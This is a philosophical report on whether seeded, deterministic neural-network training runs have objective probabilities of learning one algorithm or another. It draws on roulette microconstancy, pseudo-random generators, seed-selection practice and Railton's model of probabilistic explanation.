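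All of this assumes deterministic mode. In ordinary training, the order in which a GPU's processing units finish affects the rounding, and no configuration file records that order. The order depends on microscopic details that the macroscopic facts don't determine, just as they don't determine the microstate of the ice. Kwok and colleagues found that at the very start of training, changes even smaller than this hardware noise can send a run into a different valley of the loss. It is a separate question whether the noise can also change which algorithm a run learns. If it led one in five runs of R with seed 17 to learn B, the chance of A would be 0.8 even though the seed is recorded.

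## Chance from the dynamics: when the way seeds are chosen makes no difference

The chance that a new run of recipe R learns A depends on how people pick seeds. In the example with the default seed, it fell from 0.3 to 0.15 because half of all runs used 1234. Roulette doesn't seem to work like this. Croupiers spin their wheels with different strengths, yet red comes up about as often as black for all of them. The mathematical explanation is called the method of arbitrary functions, and some philosophers use it to find objective probabilities in deterministic processes. If seeds behaved like spins of a wheel, the 30% would be a fact about the recipe, however people picked their seeds.

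### Why a croupier's habits hardly matter

*On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the idea to Johannes von Kries, who imagined a roulette wheel with equal and infinitely narrow black and white slots. The ball would be as likely to land in any slot as in the one next to it, so black and white would be equally likely overall. Von Kries gave no precise proof, but the mathematician Henri Poincaré later did. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) places von Kries's work at least ten years before Poincaré's.

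Suppose a wheel has 40 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and turns between 5 and 15 times before it stops. The distance it turns determines the colour at the pointer. Distances from 5 to 5.025 turns give red, distances from 5.025 to 5.05 give black, and so on.

Suppose the croupier prefers hard spins. The probability density of the distance rises linearly from 0 at 5 turns to 0.2 at 15 turns, a slope of 0.02 per turn. Each black band starts 0.025 turns after the red band before it, so the density there is higher by 0.02 × 0.025, or 0.0005. Multiplying by the width of the band, 0.025, gives black an advantage of 0.0000125 in each pair of bands. There are 200 pairs, so black's total advantage is 0.0025. The probability of red is therefore 49.875%.

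| How the croupier spins | Red on a wheel with 2 sectors | Red on a wheel with 40 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| All distances equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Long spins more likely, as above | 47.5% | 49.875% |
| Short spins more likely, in the mirror image | 52.5% | 50.125% |
| Aims for red and gets it three times in four | 75% | 75% |

For a continuous density on this wheel, the general rule is:

distance of P(red) from ½ ≤ steepest slope × sector width × range of distances / 4

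Halving the width of the sectors halves the largest possible error. *Less is Different* (2011) explains that the probability of red tends to one half as the number of sectors grows, whatever the details of how the wheel spins and slows. Poincaré also proved that the final angle on a fixed wheel becomes more evenly distributed as the wheel turns for longer, provided the starting angle and speed have any joint density. This density is the "arbitrary function". The last croupier in the table is an exception only because that croupier controls the wheel to within a fortieth of a turn.

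### Microconstancy

Eberhard Hopf extended Poincaré's result in the 1930s, and Strevens builds a philosophical account on Hopf's version in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. He calls a process microconstant for an outcome if, within any small but not too small range of starting conditions, the same proportion leads to that outcome. This proportion is called the strike ratio. For red on our wheel it is one half, and if a third of the sectors were red it would be a third. A spread of starting conditions is macroperiodic if it is nearly flat over each of these small ranges. When a microconstant process has macroperiodic starting conditions, the frequency of the outcome is close to the strike ratio.

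The strike ratio depends on the mechanics of the wheel, and some wheels have no strike ratio. Strevens notes that a wheel that wobbles as it turns may not be microconstant. In roulette, where a ball runs around the rim, a slight tilt can disrupt the pattern. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) reports that a tilt of 0.2° creates a large region of the rim from which the ball will not fall, which helps gamblers predict where it will land.

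Because real wheels spin at finite speeds, Strevens requires the red and black bands to be narrow enough at the speeds people actually use, rather than relying on Poincaré's and Hopf's limits.

### Real coins

A coin toss is similar. A little more spin turns heads into tails, and a little more turns it back. According to Science News, Joseph Keller proved in 1986 that a toss is fair if the coin spins perfectly around a horizontal axis through its centre. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery later argued that people make coins wobble. A wobbling coin spends more of its flight with its starting side up. Using measurements of real tosses, they predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time.

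Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, tested this prediction with 350,757 flips by 48 people, who used 44 kinds of coin and filmed themselves. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times (50.8%) and on heads 175,421 times (50.0%). People started each flip with whichever side had landed up on the previous one, so heads and tails started on top about equally often, and the bias towards the starting side favoured neither overall.

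However, people differed in how often their coins landed on the side they started on. The individual rates listed in a 2023 preprint by Bartoš and colleagues ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, the highest coming from someone with 1,682 same-side landings in 2,800 flips. The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins, perhaps because practice reduced the wobble. So who tosses the coin makes no visible difference to how often it lands heads when the starting side varies, but it does affect how often the coin lands on its starting side.

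### The probability that goes in

The calculation for the wheel began with a probability density over distances, so it derived one probability from another. Someone who doubts that a deterministic wheel has chances will also doubt that the croupier's arm does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Strevens, in an earlier book, doesn't ask what the probabilities over starting conditions represent.

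In the later paper, Strevens accepts that the mechanics alone isn't enough. He replaces the probability distribution with facts about frequencies. On his account, red has a probability of one half if three conditions hold:

1. The wheel is microconstant for red, with a strike ratio of one half.
2. In nearly all long series of actual spins, the speeds form a macroperiodic set.
3. This smoothness is robust, meaning that it would also hold in series of spins that people could have made but didn't.

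The third condition rules out flukes. Strevens imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red, and by luck 90% of the draws are red. If probability were just actual frequency, the probability of red would be 90%. But another 500 draws would probably have been about half red, so the 90% isn't robust. The smooth spread of spin speeds is robust because of how human bodies work. A person would still produce it if they spun the wheel at slightly different moments or spun a different wheel.

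To avoid bringing probability back in, Strevens takes "probably" to mean "in nearly all the closest possible situations". He adds that we confidently make such claims even when we doubt that any physical probability covers those situations. "Nearly all" still requires a way to measure sets of possible situations, and he uses the ordinary measures of time and distance. A critic could object that this is really a probability distribution. But the choice of measure matters much less than it would without microconstancy, since any reasonable measure gives nearly the same answer.

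Others fill the gap differently. Jacob Rosenthal defines the probability of an outcome as the proportion of possible starting states that lead to it, provided that the proportion is about the same in every region that isn't too small. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* uses reasonable starting credences for the same purpose. Strevens's version is the most useful for seeds because researchers can check some of its conditions.

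### Seeds in place of spin speeds

Recipe R would be microconstant for A if every moderately large range of seeds contained about 30% that lead to A. Ranges of ten seeds are too small, because even if the seeds' results were unrelated, a range would often contain only one seed that leads to A, or as many as five. In ranges of 1,000 seeds with unrelated results, the share would usually be between 27% and 33%. A program with 32-bit seeds has more than four million such ranges.

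A wheel's mechanics produce this pattern because a slightly harder spin turns the wheel slightly further and brings the next colour to the pointer. Seeds have no comparable order. Training uses only the sequence that the generator computes from the seed, so the generator has to turn neighbouring seeds into very different sequences. If neighbouring seeds gave similar starting weights, a long stretch of them might all lead to A, like one very wide red sector.

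People don't supply a smooth spread of seeds either. Many use 0, 42 or a program's default. *Advancing 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) used a more systematic method, dividing the range of seeds accepted by NumPy, a standard numerical library, by 60 and multiplying the result by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This gave seeds from 71582788 to 357913941. They look more random than 1 to 5, but they are still five isolated values. With a good generator, they should be no better or worse than 1 to 5.

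Seeds 1 to 1,000 fill their range evenly, so they roughly meet the smoothness condition. But for successive results to be independent, Strevens also requires pairs of successive starting conditions to be spread smoothly, and these pairs are not. Each seed is the previous seed plus one, so the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on all lie on a single line when plotted. If the results are still unrelated, it is because the generator has removed the pattern.

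### What a good generator guarantees

Computer scientists have a precise standard for this. In the definition by Salil Vadhan that Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, quotes, a sequence is pseudo-random if "no efficient algorithm can distinguish" it from a truly random one. More exactly, let a test be any program that reads a sequence of bits and outputs 1 or 0. A generator is computationally pseudo-random if, for every test that runs within some generous time limit:

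|P(test gives 1 on the generator's output) − P(test gives 1 on truly random bits)| ≤ ε

Here ε is a very small number, and the first probability assumes that every seed is equally likely.

The test can be a program that uses the bits to run recipe R, checks whether the network learned A, and outputs 1 if it did. If this program runs within the time limit, the share of seeds for which the network learns A can differ by at most ε from the probability of A with truly random bits. Otherwise, the program would distinguish the generator's bits from truly random ones. Any two generators that meet the standard must therefore give almost the same share of A, so the 30% would depend on the recipe and not on the generator.

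But this guarantee applies only to seeds drawn evenly from the whole range. It implies nothing about seed 17 and little about seeds 0 to 999. All thousand of these seeds could lead to A, and this would change the share of the four billion seeds that lead to A by less than one part in a million.

Real generators also fall short of the definition. If the seed has only 32 bits, a test can try every seed and check whether any of them produces the sequence. The Mersenne Twister, a popular generator mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate all the rest. These weaknesses probably make no difference to training, which doesn't search for seeds or reconstruct the generator's internal state, but this is an assumption that researchers can test.

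### Comparing three sets of seeds

The team could run recipe R another 3,000 times, in three sets of 1,000.

| Seeds | Generator | What a different share of A would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | The usual one | (The set for comparison) |
| 1,000 seeds drawn from physical noise, such as electrical noise in a chip | The usual one | The results depend on which seeds people pick |
| 0 to 999 | One of a different design | At least one generator leaves a pattern that affects training, or mixes these low seeds badly |

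If the true share is 30% in two of the sets, their observed shares will be within about 4 percentage points of each other 95% of the time (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/1,000) = 0.04). Counts of 300, 318 and 287 would therefore be unremarkable, while 300, 310 and 420 would point to a problem with a generator. Small differences take many more runs to detect, which is why the coin study had to be so large. The team would need about 33,000 runs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point.

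In the second set, noise picks the seeds, but the generator still produces the numbers. A stricter experiment would bypass the generator and use the noise directly to set the starting weights and the order of the data. If the team saved the noise to a file, these runs would be bitwise repeatable too.

The toy generator from the start of the report, whose numbers alternate between odd and even, shows what failure could look like. If a run learned A only when its first two random numbers were both even, truly random numbers would produce A a quarter of the time, but the toy generator never would. If a run learned A whenever its first number was even, every odd seed would lead to A and every even seed to B. Half the runs with seeds 0 to 999 would then learn A, but someone who used only multiples of ten would never see A.

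Seeds can also be related because of where they come from. If a program takes its seed from a clock that counts seconds, and a script starts 100 runs within the same second, all 100 runs get the same seed. In deterministic mode, they produce 100 copies of one network, which count as a single result.

### Seeds chosen for their results

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested an unusually large number of seeds, up to 10,000 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Picard also tested a smaller number on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, starting from pretrained networks. One aim was to find "black swans", seeds with radically different results. The spread in accuracy was not very large, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or much worse than average.

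We should expect this from trying so many seeds. Apicella and colleagues found standard deviations of up to about 0.4 percentage points on the same photographs. If accuracy follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, the best of 10,000 seeds will typically be about 1.5 points above the mean. Reporting only that seed would make the recipe look better than it is.

Picking a seed by its result is sometimes reasonable. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece, recommends searching for a good seed, as one would for a good learning rate, if the aim is to get a good model. It warns against other practices, such as using a single fixed seed for replicability. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers it examined used seeds in at least one way it considers risky.

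However, seeds chosen by their results can't be used to estimate how often R leads to A. A researcher who wants an A network and tries up to ten new seeds will find one 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If everyone did this and published only the last run, nearly all published runs of R would have learned A.

Strevens discusses a similar case, a trickster who controls a wheel finely enough to get red 75% of the time. He says that the trickster's spins have no microconstant probability of red, because they don't come from the usual process that makes speeds smooth. They might still have a probability of about 75% that derives from the trickster's own habits. Controlling a wheel like this takes extraordinary skill, but anyone can control the outcome of a seeded run by looking up an old result and reusing its seed. A wheel's narrow sectors keep the frequency of red stable even when the croupier wants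 to cheat, while a good generator keeps the frequency of A stable only if the people choosing seeds don't yet know what those seeds lead to.

This also suggests a new answer to the puzzle about running seed 17 twice. Strevens groups trials by the process that produces their starting conditions. On Monday the team picked 17 without knowing its result, so Monday's run belongs with other runs whose seeds were picked blindly. Of those runs, 30% learn A. On Tuesday the team copied a seed whose result it knew, so Tuesday's run belongs to a different group. If another team had secretly run seed 17 on Sunday, Monday's run would still have a 30% probability of learning A, because the Sunday run would not have influenced how the first team picked its seed.

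The drawback is that the probability no longer depends only on the run itself, since Monday's and Tuesday's runs are identical to the last bit. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, distinguishes general probabilities, which apply to a class of events, from single-case probabilities, which apply to one particular event. The probability that a blindly seeded run of R learns A is general. Ismael points out that any event belongs to many classes with different general probabilities, and that it is far from trivial to know which of these is right for the single case. Monday's run, for example, belongs to the class of blindly seeded runs of R, where the probability of learning A is 0.3, and to the class of runs of R with seed 17, where it is 1.

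### Random-looking results without chance

The results of seeds 0 to 999, listed in order, might begin B, B, A, B, A, A, B. If the generator is good, no ordinary statistical test will find a pattern in the list, so it can look as if chance produced it.

Eagle warns against this inference by separating two senses of "random". A random process involves chance, while a random product is a sequence without order or pattern, whatever produced it. A fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row, which would be an orderly product of a chancy process. Under the usual mathematical definition, roughly, a finite sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Pseudo-random sequences aren't random products by this standard, because a short program and a seed can produce a very long one. Eagle adds that they aren't products of chance either.

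In his encyclopedia entry, Eagle qualifies that last point. If a program takes its seed from a clock and starts at a chance time, the sequence it produces comes about by chance. The sequence still isn't patternless, because the same short program would have produced it if someone had typed in the seed. So we can't tell from the sequence's random look whether chance was involved. Eagle thinks that a patternless sequence is normally good evidence of a chancy process, but pseudo-random sequences make that evidence less secure because they look just the same.

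Whether chance was involved doesn't matter for estimating the share of A, just as it doesn't for the pollster's survey. In an example from the same entry, a researcher who is confident that people's incomes are unrelated to their birth minute can sample everyone whose birth minute ends in 7.

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, had earlier proposed a looser definition of randomness as a kind of unpredictability. By that definition, the result of a new seed could count as random for a team that can't predict it without training the network. After the team ran seed 17 on Monday, its result would no longer be random for them.

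## Railton's account of explaining improbable outcomes

On Eagle's looser definition, whether a run's result is random depends on what the team knows. In the philosopher Carl Hempel's model of explanation, which was the standard one for many years, whether a probability explains an event similarly depends on what people currently believe. The probability must also be high, so on his model nothing explains the 50 runs in 1,000 that learned A under recipe R′. Peter Railton argued instead that we can explain improbable events just as well as probable ones. He restricts his account to processes that are really indeterministic, so it applies to those 50 runs only if training is such a process.

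### Hempel: explaining by expecting

For Hempel, an explanation is an argument that shows why we should have expected the event. Sometimes laws and particular facts entail that the event happens. If the laws only make it probable, the argument is inductive. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, gives its basic form:

1. The probability that a thing of kind F has feature G is r.
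2. This thing is of kind F.
3. So, with support r, this thing has feature G.

The number r measures how strongly the first two statements support the third. When r is close to 1, we can be practically certain of the third.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gives the example of a patient called Jones who has infectious mononucleosis, a disease that makes the lymph glands swell in 99% of cases. Hempel's model can explain why Jones's glands swell if they do, but not why they fail to swell if they don't.

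Suppose we then learn that Jones had the disease once before without any swelling, and that such people have a 90% probability of avoiding swelling again. Now we can explain the absence of swelling, but no longer its presence. The two arguments support opposite conclusions, although all their premises are true. To resolve this conflict, Hempel required an explanation to use the narrowest class that we currently believe the case belongs to and in which the probability is different. Whether an argument is an explanation therefore depends on our beliefs, and it can stop being one when we learn something new.

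A seeded run would change status even faster than Jones. The model could explain why a run of R′ learned B, which has a probability of 95%. But once somebody runs a particular seed and finds that it leads to A, the narrowest class becomes "runs of R′ with this seed", in which A has a probability of 1.

Salmon recounts in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that Railton later traced the problem to two things Hempel wanted from an explanation. Hempel wanted the event to fall under a law, and he wanted us to be able to expect it. A radioactive atom's decay can meet the first requirement without the second, because it can fall under an exact probabilistic law and still be very unlikely. Hempel kept the second requirement and gave up on explaining such events, while Railton dropped it and kept the first, which allows them to be explained.

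### A wheel with 99 red stops

Richard Jeffrey had already objected that statistical explanations are not normally inferences. He thought that we explain the result of a random process by describing the process and the probabilistic law it follows, and that this description is the same whichever result occurs. He accepted Hempel's arguments as explanations only in "beautiful" cases, where the result is so probable that anyone making a decision could treat it as certain.

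Railton agrees with Jeffrey's main point but rejects his exception for almost certain results. He imagines a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same mechanism produces both results. Each red stop also has a probability of only 1%, so we couldn't explain why the wheel stopped at any particular one, even though it has to stop at a particular one to stop on red. And if we understand a result by understanding the process, as Jeffrey says, it shouldn't matter whether the result was almost certain. People can sensibly ignore tiny chances when they make decisions, but very improbable things do happen, and then they need explaining too.

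### Five lines for one uranium nucleus

Railton's own model is the deductive-nomological-probabilistic, or D-N-P, explanation ("nomological" means involving laws). His main example is a single uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a short interval. Railton gives the average lifetime of such nuclei as 6.5 billion years, so the probability that a particular nucleus decays in a given second is about 1 in 200 million billion.

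| Line | General form | The uranium nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A derivation of the law from a theory of the process | Quantum mechanics gives the probability that an alpha particle escapes from such a nucleus |
| Law | At any time, anything that is F has probability p of becoming G | Every uranium-238 nucleus has probability 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in an interval of length t, unless outside radiation disturbs it |
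| Fact | This thing was F | This was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus |
| Probability | So this thing had probability p of becoming G | So this nucleus had probability 1 − e^(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle |
| Outcome | (It did become G) | (It did emit one) |

Here λ is the decay constant, the probability per unit of time that a single nucleus will decay. It does not depend on the nucleus's age.

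Railton includes the theory line because he doesn't think a law alone explains enough. "Whenever the barometer falls, the weather turns bad" lets us predict a storm, but barometers don't cause storms. "Whenever the air pressure falls, the weather turns bad" at least includes a cause, but we still don't know how falling pressure produces bad weather. For uranium, physicists can describe the mechanism. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high, so under classical physics the particle can't escape. Under quantum mechanics, it has a small probability of being found outside the barrier, and the equations give the value of λ.

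The law has to apply to each individual nucleus. A statement about how many nuclei in a large sample decay each year is not enough, because it doesn't imply a probability for any particular nucleus. Railton therefore understands the probability as a propensity, the strength of a physical tendency in the individual system. He admits that propensities are notoriously unclear, and that his model works only if we can make sense of them or of some other objective probability for single cases.

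The first four lines contain an ordinary deduction, but it shows only that the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying. In the outcome line, which he calls a "parenthetic addendum", Railton adds that the nucleus did decay, which doesn't follow from the other lines. Railton thinks it shouldn't follow, because if it did, the decay would not have happened by chance.

Railton requires an explanation's premises to be true, which avoids Hempel's dependence on current beliefs. In explaining the alpha decay of uranium-238, one premise is a law that gives a nucleus's probability of decaying. About 23% of the alpha particles have an energy of 4.13 million electronvolts, and the other 77% have 4.18 million. This difference doesn't make the law false, because according to nuclear theory every nucleus could have decayed either way, and the law gives the total probability of a decay at either energy.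 But Railton also imagines that 23% of the nuclei have a hidden structure that allows only the lower energy, that the rest allow only the higher one, and that the two kinds have different probabilities of decaying. The law would still correctly predict how many nuclei in a large sample decay, but it would be false because no nucleus would have the probability it states. An explanation that used it would fail, even if nobody had discovered the hidden structure.

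### The milkweed that survived

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, adds an example borrowed from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A healthy milkweed has a 0.9999 probability of surviving the next 24 hours. Someone sprays a patch of milkweed with a herbicide that reduces that probability to 0.05, and a day later one fully sprayed plant is still alive. Railton's explanation is that the spray left the plant with a 0.05 probability of surviving, and by chance it survived.

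The spraying belongs in the explanation of the plant's survival even though it made survival less likely. Railton would hesitate to call it a cause, so he concludes that probabilistic explanation is not just a kind of causal explanation. He also denies that a higher probability would have made the explanation better, though other philosophers disagree.

This explanation doesn't show why the plant survived rather than died. Railton writes that probabilistic explanations "do not show this and should not try". A neighbouring plant could have received the same dose, had the same probability of surviving, and died. If there were a reason one survived and the other didn't, the result would not have been a matter of chance.

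In a note, Railton says he is assuming that the herbicide's effect is genuinely probabilistic, perhaps because chance affects where electrons are when chemicals bond. Answering "by chance" to "why did it survive rather than die?" depends on this assumption. If the surviving plant had thicker leaves, and any plant with leaves like that would have survived the same dose, then the leaves would explain its survival and "by chance" would be the wrong answer.

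### Objections to the last line

Salmon points out that an explanation of the decay would be trivially circular if one of its premises were that the decay occurred. Railton avoids this by denying that explanations are always arguments. For him, an explanation is an account that may contain arguments, and the statement that the decay occurred is the part of the account that no argument can supply.

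Erdenk (2016), in *Objections to Railton's Deductive-Nomological Model about Probabilistic Explanation*, thinks that Railton describes the line inconsistently. In 1978 Railton wrote that it gives information about the decay's causal origin, but in 1981 he wrote that it brings "no news", because we already knew about the decay when we asked for an explanation. Erdenk also thinks that an account which includes the event it explains must use that event as part of its own explanation.

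The two statements are in some tension, but we can reconcile them. We already knew that the decay happened. The full account adds that the decay realized a small physical possibility, which the lines above describe. The outcome line also lets us connect one explanation to the next. To explain a mark on a photographic plate next to the uranium, we need to start from the fact that a decay occurred, not from its tiny probability. Erdenk objects that a statement can't be a premise in the explanation of the mark if it isn't one in the explanation of the decay, but the same statement often has different roles in different arguments.

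The first four lines of the explanation are the same whether or not the atom emits a particle, which is harder to accept. One may therefore doubt that they explain either result. Railton can reply that when an event happens by chance, there is nothing else to cite. This is a good reply for uranium if the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, but it works only where there is in fact nothing else.

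### A cat, a timer and an electric floor

Gluck and Gimbel (1997) attack the model differently in *An Intervening Cause Counterexample to Railton's DNP Model of Explanation*. Critics had refuted similar models with cases in which one cause starts to produce an event, but another intervenes and produces it instead. The usual cases don't work against Railton's model, so Gluck and Gimbel designed a new one, which Erdenk describes in detail.

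A cat is in a box with a dispenser of poison gas. Someone presses a button, which activates a detector next to a quantum system that has a one-half probability of decaying. If the system decays, a timer starts, and after 11 hours and 50 minutes the gas kills the cat. A separate device contains another quantum system with the same probability of decaying. If that one decays, the device stops the timer and measures the particle's spin, which is equally likely to be up or down. If the spin is down, the device electrocutes the cat.

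Without the separate device, the cat has a 50% probability of dying within 12 hours. Activating the device doesn't change this. Half the time the device detects nothing, and the gas then kills the cat in half of those cases, which gives 25%. In another 25% of cases, the spin is down and the cat dies from the shock, which brings the total to 50%.

Now suppose the timer is running when the device detects a particle with spin down. The shock kills the cat, and the gas never reaches it. We could still write a D-N-P explanation that cites only the button, and every line of it would be true: pressing the button gives a cat a 50% probability of dying within 12 hours, someone pressed it, and the cat died.

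The same can happen with training. The team launches R′ with a seed from the clock. An hour later, a colleague deletes the unfinished run and launches R′ again with a new seed from the clock, and this run learns A. If a launch gives a 5% probability of finding an A network in the folder the next morning, the colleague's interference doesn't change that probability, but the first launch still isn't why the folder contains an A network.

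Railton's 1981 paper offers a reply. He describes a complete explanation as one that follows every link in the chain leading to the event, so it would have to include the spin measurement and the current through the floor. This protects his ideal of a complete explanation but not the five-line schema, since an account can meet all of the schema's requirements and still cite the wrong cause.

### "Pseudo-random" processes

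Railton, whose examples were atoms and wheels, used "pseudo-random" for processes that only look indeterministic because their workings are obscure or nobody controls how they start. In his 1978 discussion of Hempel, he concludes that a statistical explanation of such a process is impossible, because no probabilistic law governs it. He notes that Hempel came to agree.

Railton again uses the example of mononucleosis. The 1% of patients without swelling might be exceptions because the disease randomly fails to cause it. Or each patient might belong from the start to one of two kinds, one that always develops swelling and one that never does. In that case, "99% of cases involve swelling" is only a statement of how common the two kinds are, not a law.

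Railton admits that his account rules out explanations based on many familiar probabilities, including those in gambling, weather forecasting, life-insurance tables and classical thermodynamics, if the underlying processes are deterministic. He accepts this because "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." He thinks people should go on using such probabilities for practical purposes, but shouldn't base explanations on probabilities that play no part in producing the events.

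Seeds fit this description closely. Some lead to A under R′ and the others lead to B, and each seed's kind is fixed before anyone uses it. The results look patternless, but this doesn't matter because Railton, like Eagle, distinguishes a chance process from a patternless result. In his example, an indeterministic coin happens to land heads on every even-numbered toss and tails on every odd-numbered one, yet each toss had a one-half probability of heads.

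### A D-N-P explanation of a run under R′

Suppose a run of R′ with seed 23 learned A. If the 5% were a chance, we could explain this in the same way as the milkweed's survival.

| Line | The run with seed 23 | If every run's chance of A is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A derivation of the law from a theory of training | Fails, because no true theory implies a false law |
| Law | Every run of R′ has probability 0.05 of learning A | False |
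| Fact | This was a run of R′ | True |
| Probability | So this run had probability 0.05 of learning A | False, though it follows from the two lines above |
| Outcome | (It did learn A) | True |

The problem starts with the law in the explanation, which says that each run has a 5% probability of learning A. If there are no deterministic chances, that probability is 1 for 5% of seeds and 0 for the rest. The law would then be like the uranium law in Railton's example of hidden structure. It would correctly predict that about 50 runs in 1,000 will learn A, but it would be false of every individual run.

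Railton's requirement that the probability be derived from a theory would be a problem even if there were such chances. He lets people leave out the derivation if they could supply it. Physicists can supply it for uranium decay, but the team got its 5% by counting runs and has no theory from which to derive it.

If physics is indeterministic, the run does have a D-N-P explanation, but the probability in it is not 0.05. A stray particle could flip a bit and change the result, so the accurate law would be that every run of R′ with seed 23 on this machine has a probability very close to 1 of learning A. Railton welcomes explanations like this. He points out that a revolution with overwhelming popular support would still have failed if all the unstable nuclei on earth had happened to undergo fission in rapid succession, so strictly speaking even its success has a probabilistic explanation.

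### Chances that would repair the law

The theories of deterministic chance in the earlier sections differ in how much of the explanation they can save.

In Glynn's theory, chances belong to levels, and the law would be true if R′ and its 5% probability belong to a level whose laws leave out seeds. Railton objects that giving one nucleus two unequal probabilities of the same decay would tolerate a contradiction. Glynn can answer that 0.05 and 1 don't conflict if they belong to different levels. But Railton also requires the probability to help bring about the result. In seed 23's run, the generator and the training steps bring it about, and it is hard to see how the 0.05 probability could contribute anything more. List and Pivato's chances, which come from grouping detailed states together, have the same difficulty. To use either theory, we would have to keep the form of Railton's explanation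 and drop his requirement that the process be indeterministic.

Railton's law applies "at any time", but on Loewer's theory the chance of A changes once the program has saved a seed. We could rewrite the law to state that whenever a program running R′ is about to take its seed from a precise clock, the run has a 0.05 chance of learning A. The rewritten law explains the result from the moment before the draw, but it doesn't explain the result if someone typed in 23 as the seed, because then there was no draw.

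Strevens's theory gives a probability of 0.05 to runs of R′ whose seeds people pick blindly. If this is only a general probability, which applies to a class of runs, it can't fill the probability line, just as Railton wouldn't accept a statement about large samples of uranium as a law about one nucleus.

Cuffaro (2008), in *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, proposes keeping the essentials of Railton's model without his commitment to propensities. This would remove one obstacle to using Loewer's or Glynn's chances in the law line. But the law line would still have to be true of each run it covers, and dropping the commitment to propensities can't guarantee that.

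A truly random seed would satisfy Railton's account without any theory of deterministic chance. Suppose that a device uses radioactive decays to pick the seed, that each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible seeds has an equal chance, and that 5% of them lead to A. Before the draw, the run then has a 0.05 chance of learning A. This figure is the sum of the chances of all the seeds that lead to A, much as the uranium law adds up the chances of decays at two energies.

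The explanation would then have two stages. In the D-N-P stage, the device had a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion of producing 23, and it did so. In the deterministic stage, the program started from 23 and ended with A. The outcome line of the D-N-P stage gives the starting point for the deterministic stage, and Railton intended it to link explanations in this way. He doesn't object to mixing the two forms of explanation, as long as nobody treats the same link as both probabilistic and deterministic.

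### The ideal explanatory text

Most real explanations contain far fewer than five lines. We might say that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium, or that a lobster is blue because of a rare random mutation. Railton's 1981 paper counts these as explanations by comparing them with an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything relevant to why the event happened. A statement gives explanatory information if it would help someone who didn't know this text answer questions about it. An explanation is therefore better the more of the text it reveals.

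The ideal text for a chance event has the D-N-P form. For a deterministic event, it is a series of deductions that covers every link in the network of causes, along with the mechanisms and the derivations of all the laws, at every level of description. Such a text might be infinitely long, and nobody tries to write one, but Railton thinks scientists aim to be able to fill in any part of it. Salmon values the distinction because it separates what is objectively relevant to an event from what a particular person wants to know about it.

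With this idea, Railton can soften his verdict on deterministic processes. If only D-N-P explanations could use probabilities, classical statistical mechanics would explain nothing, and he thinks we can't accept that. He still insists that a deterministic process has no ideal D-N-P text for a probability to give information about. But the process does have an ideal deterministic text, and Railton describes several ways statistics can give information about that text.

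Statistics can show how easily the result could have been different. A gas ends up near equilibrium from a very wide range of starting microstates, and this fact about the causes is worth knowing even if we never learn which microstate a particular gas had. Railton says we likewise learn something about an explanation of the First World War if we learn that it implies the war would have come even without a bomb in Sarajevo.

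A statistic can also summarize the starting conditions that actually occurred, in which case it gives information about the facts in the ideal text and doesn't stand in for a law. A correlation can point to a cause. Workers in cotton mills have high rates of brown lung disease, and the correlation between this disease and cotton fibre in the air identifies something the ideal text would include, even if the disease develops deterministically. Railton warns that correlations can mislead, for example about which of two things causes the other.

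Railton accepts that statistical mechanics doesn't explain why gases started out in conditions that lead to the behaviour we see. In the classical theory, those conditions come from earlier ones, and so on, so they are ultimately a brute fact.

### From seed 23 to the final weights

A deterministic explanation of our run would look like this, with θ for the weights, ξ for the random choices at each step and T for a single training step:

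1. The generator turns seed 23 into the starting weights θ₀ and the random choices ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on.
2. Recipe R′ and the program determine T.
3. θ₁ = T(θ₀; ξ₁), θ₂ = T(θ₁; ξ₂), and so on up to the final weights.
4. A network with these final weights carries out algorithm A.
5. So the run learned A.

The explanation has no closing remark in brackets, because the result follows from its other lines. The program's rules serve as the laws here, and a fuller text would derive the machine's behaviour from physics.

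A printout of every weight after every step would fill in the third line. But Railton's complaint about the barometer also applies to the printout, which shows how the weights changed but not how those changes produced A. The ideal text would also contain the larger-scale story. It might describe how some feature of the starting weights gave A an early advantage, and how the network then kept improving A instead of developing B. Researchers can easily produce the printout, but they would need to do further research to find the larger-scale story.

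Robert Batterman has questioned whether even a complete text of this kind would be enough. In his example, which Erdenk retells, someone slowly adds weight to the top of an upright strip of steel until it buckles to the left. A complete causal story might end with a single air molecule that pushed the strip that way. But it would leave out the fact that the loaded strip was unstable, so almost any tiny push could have decided the direction. Similarly, a printout of our run would show every effect of seed 23 but not whether a slightly different start would have led to B.

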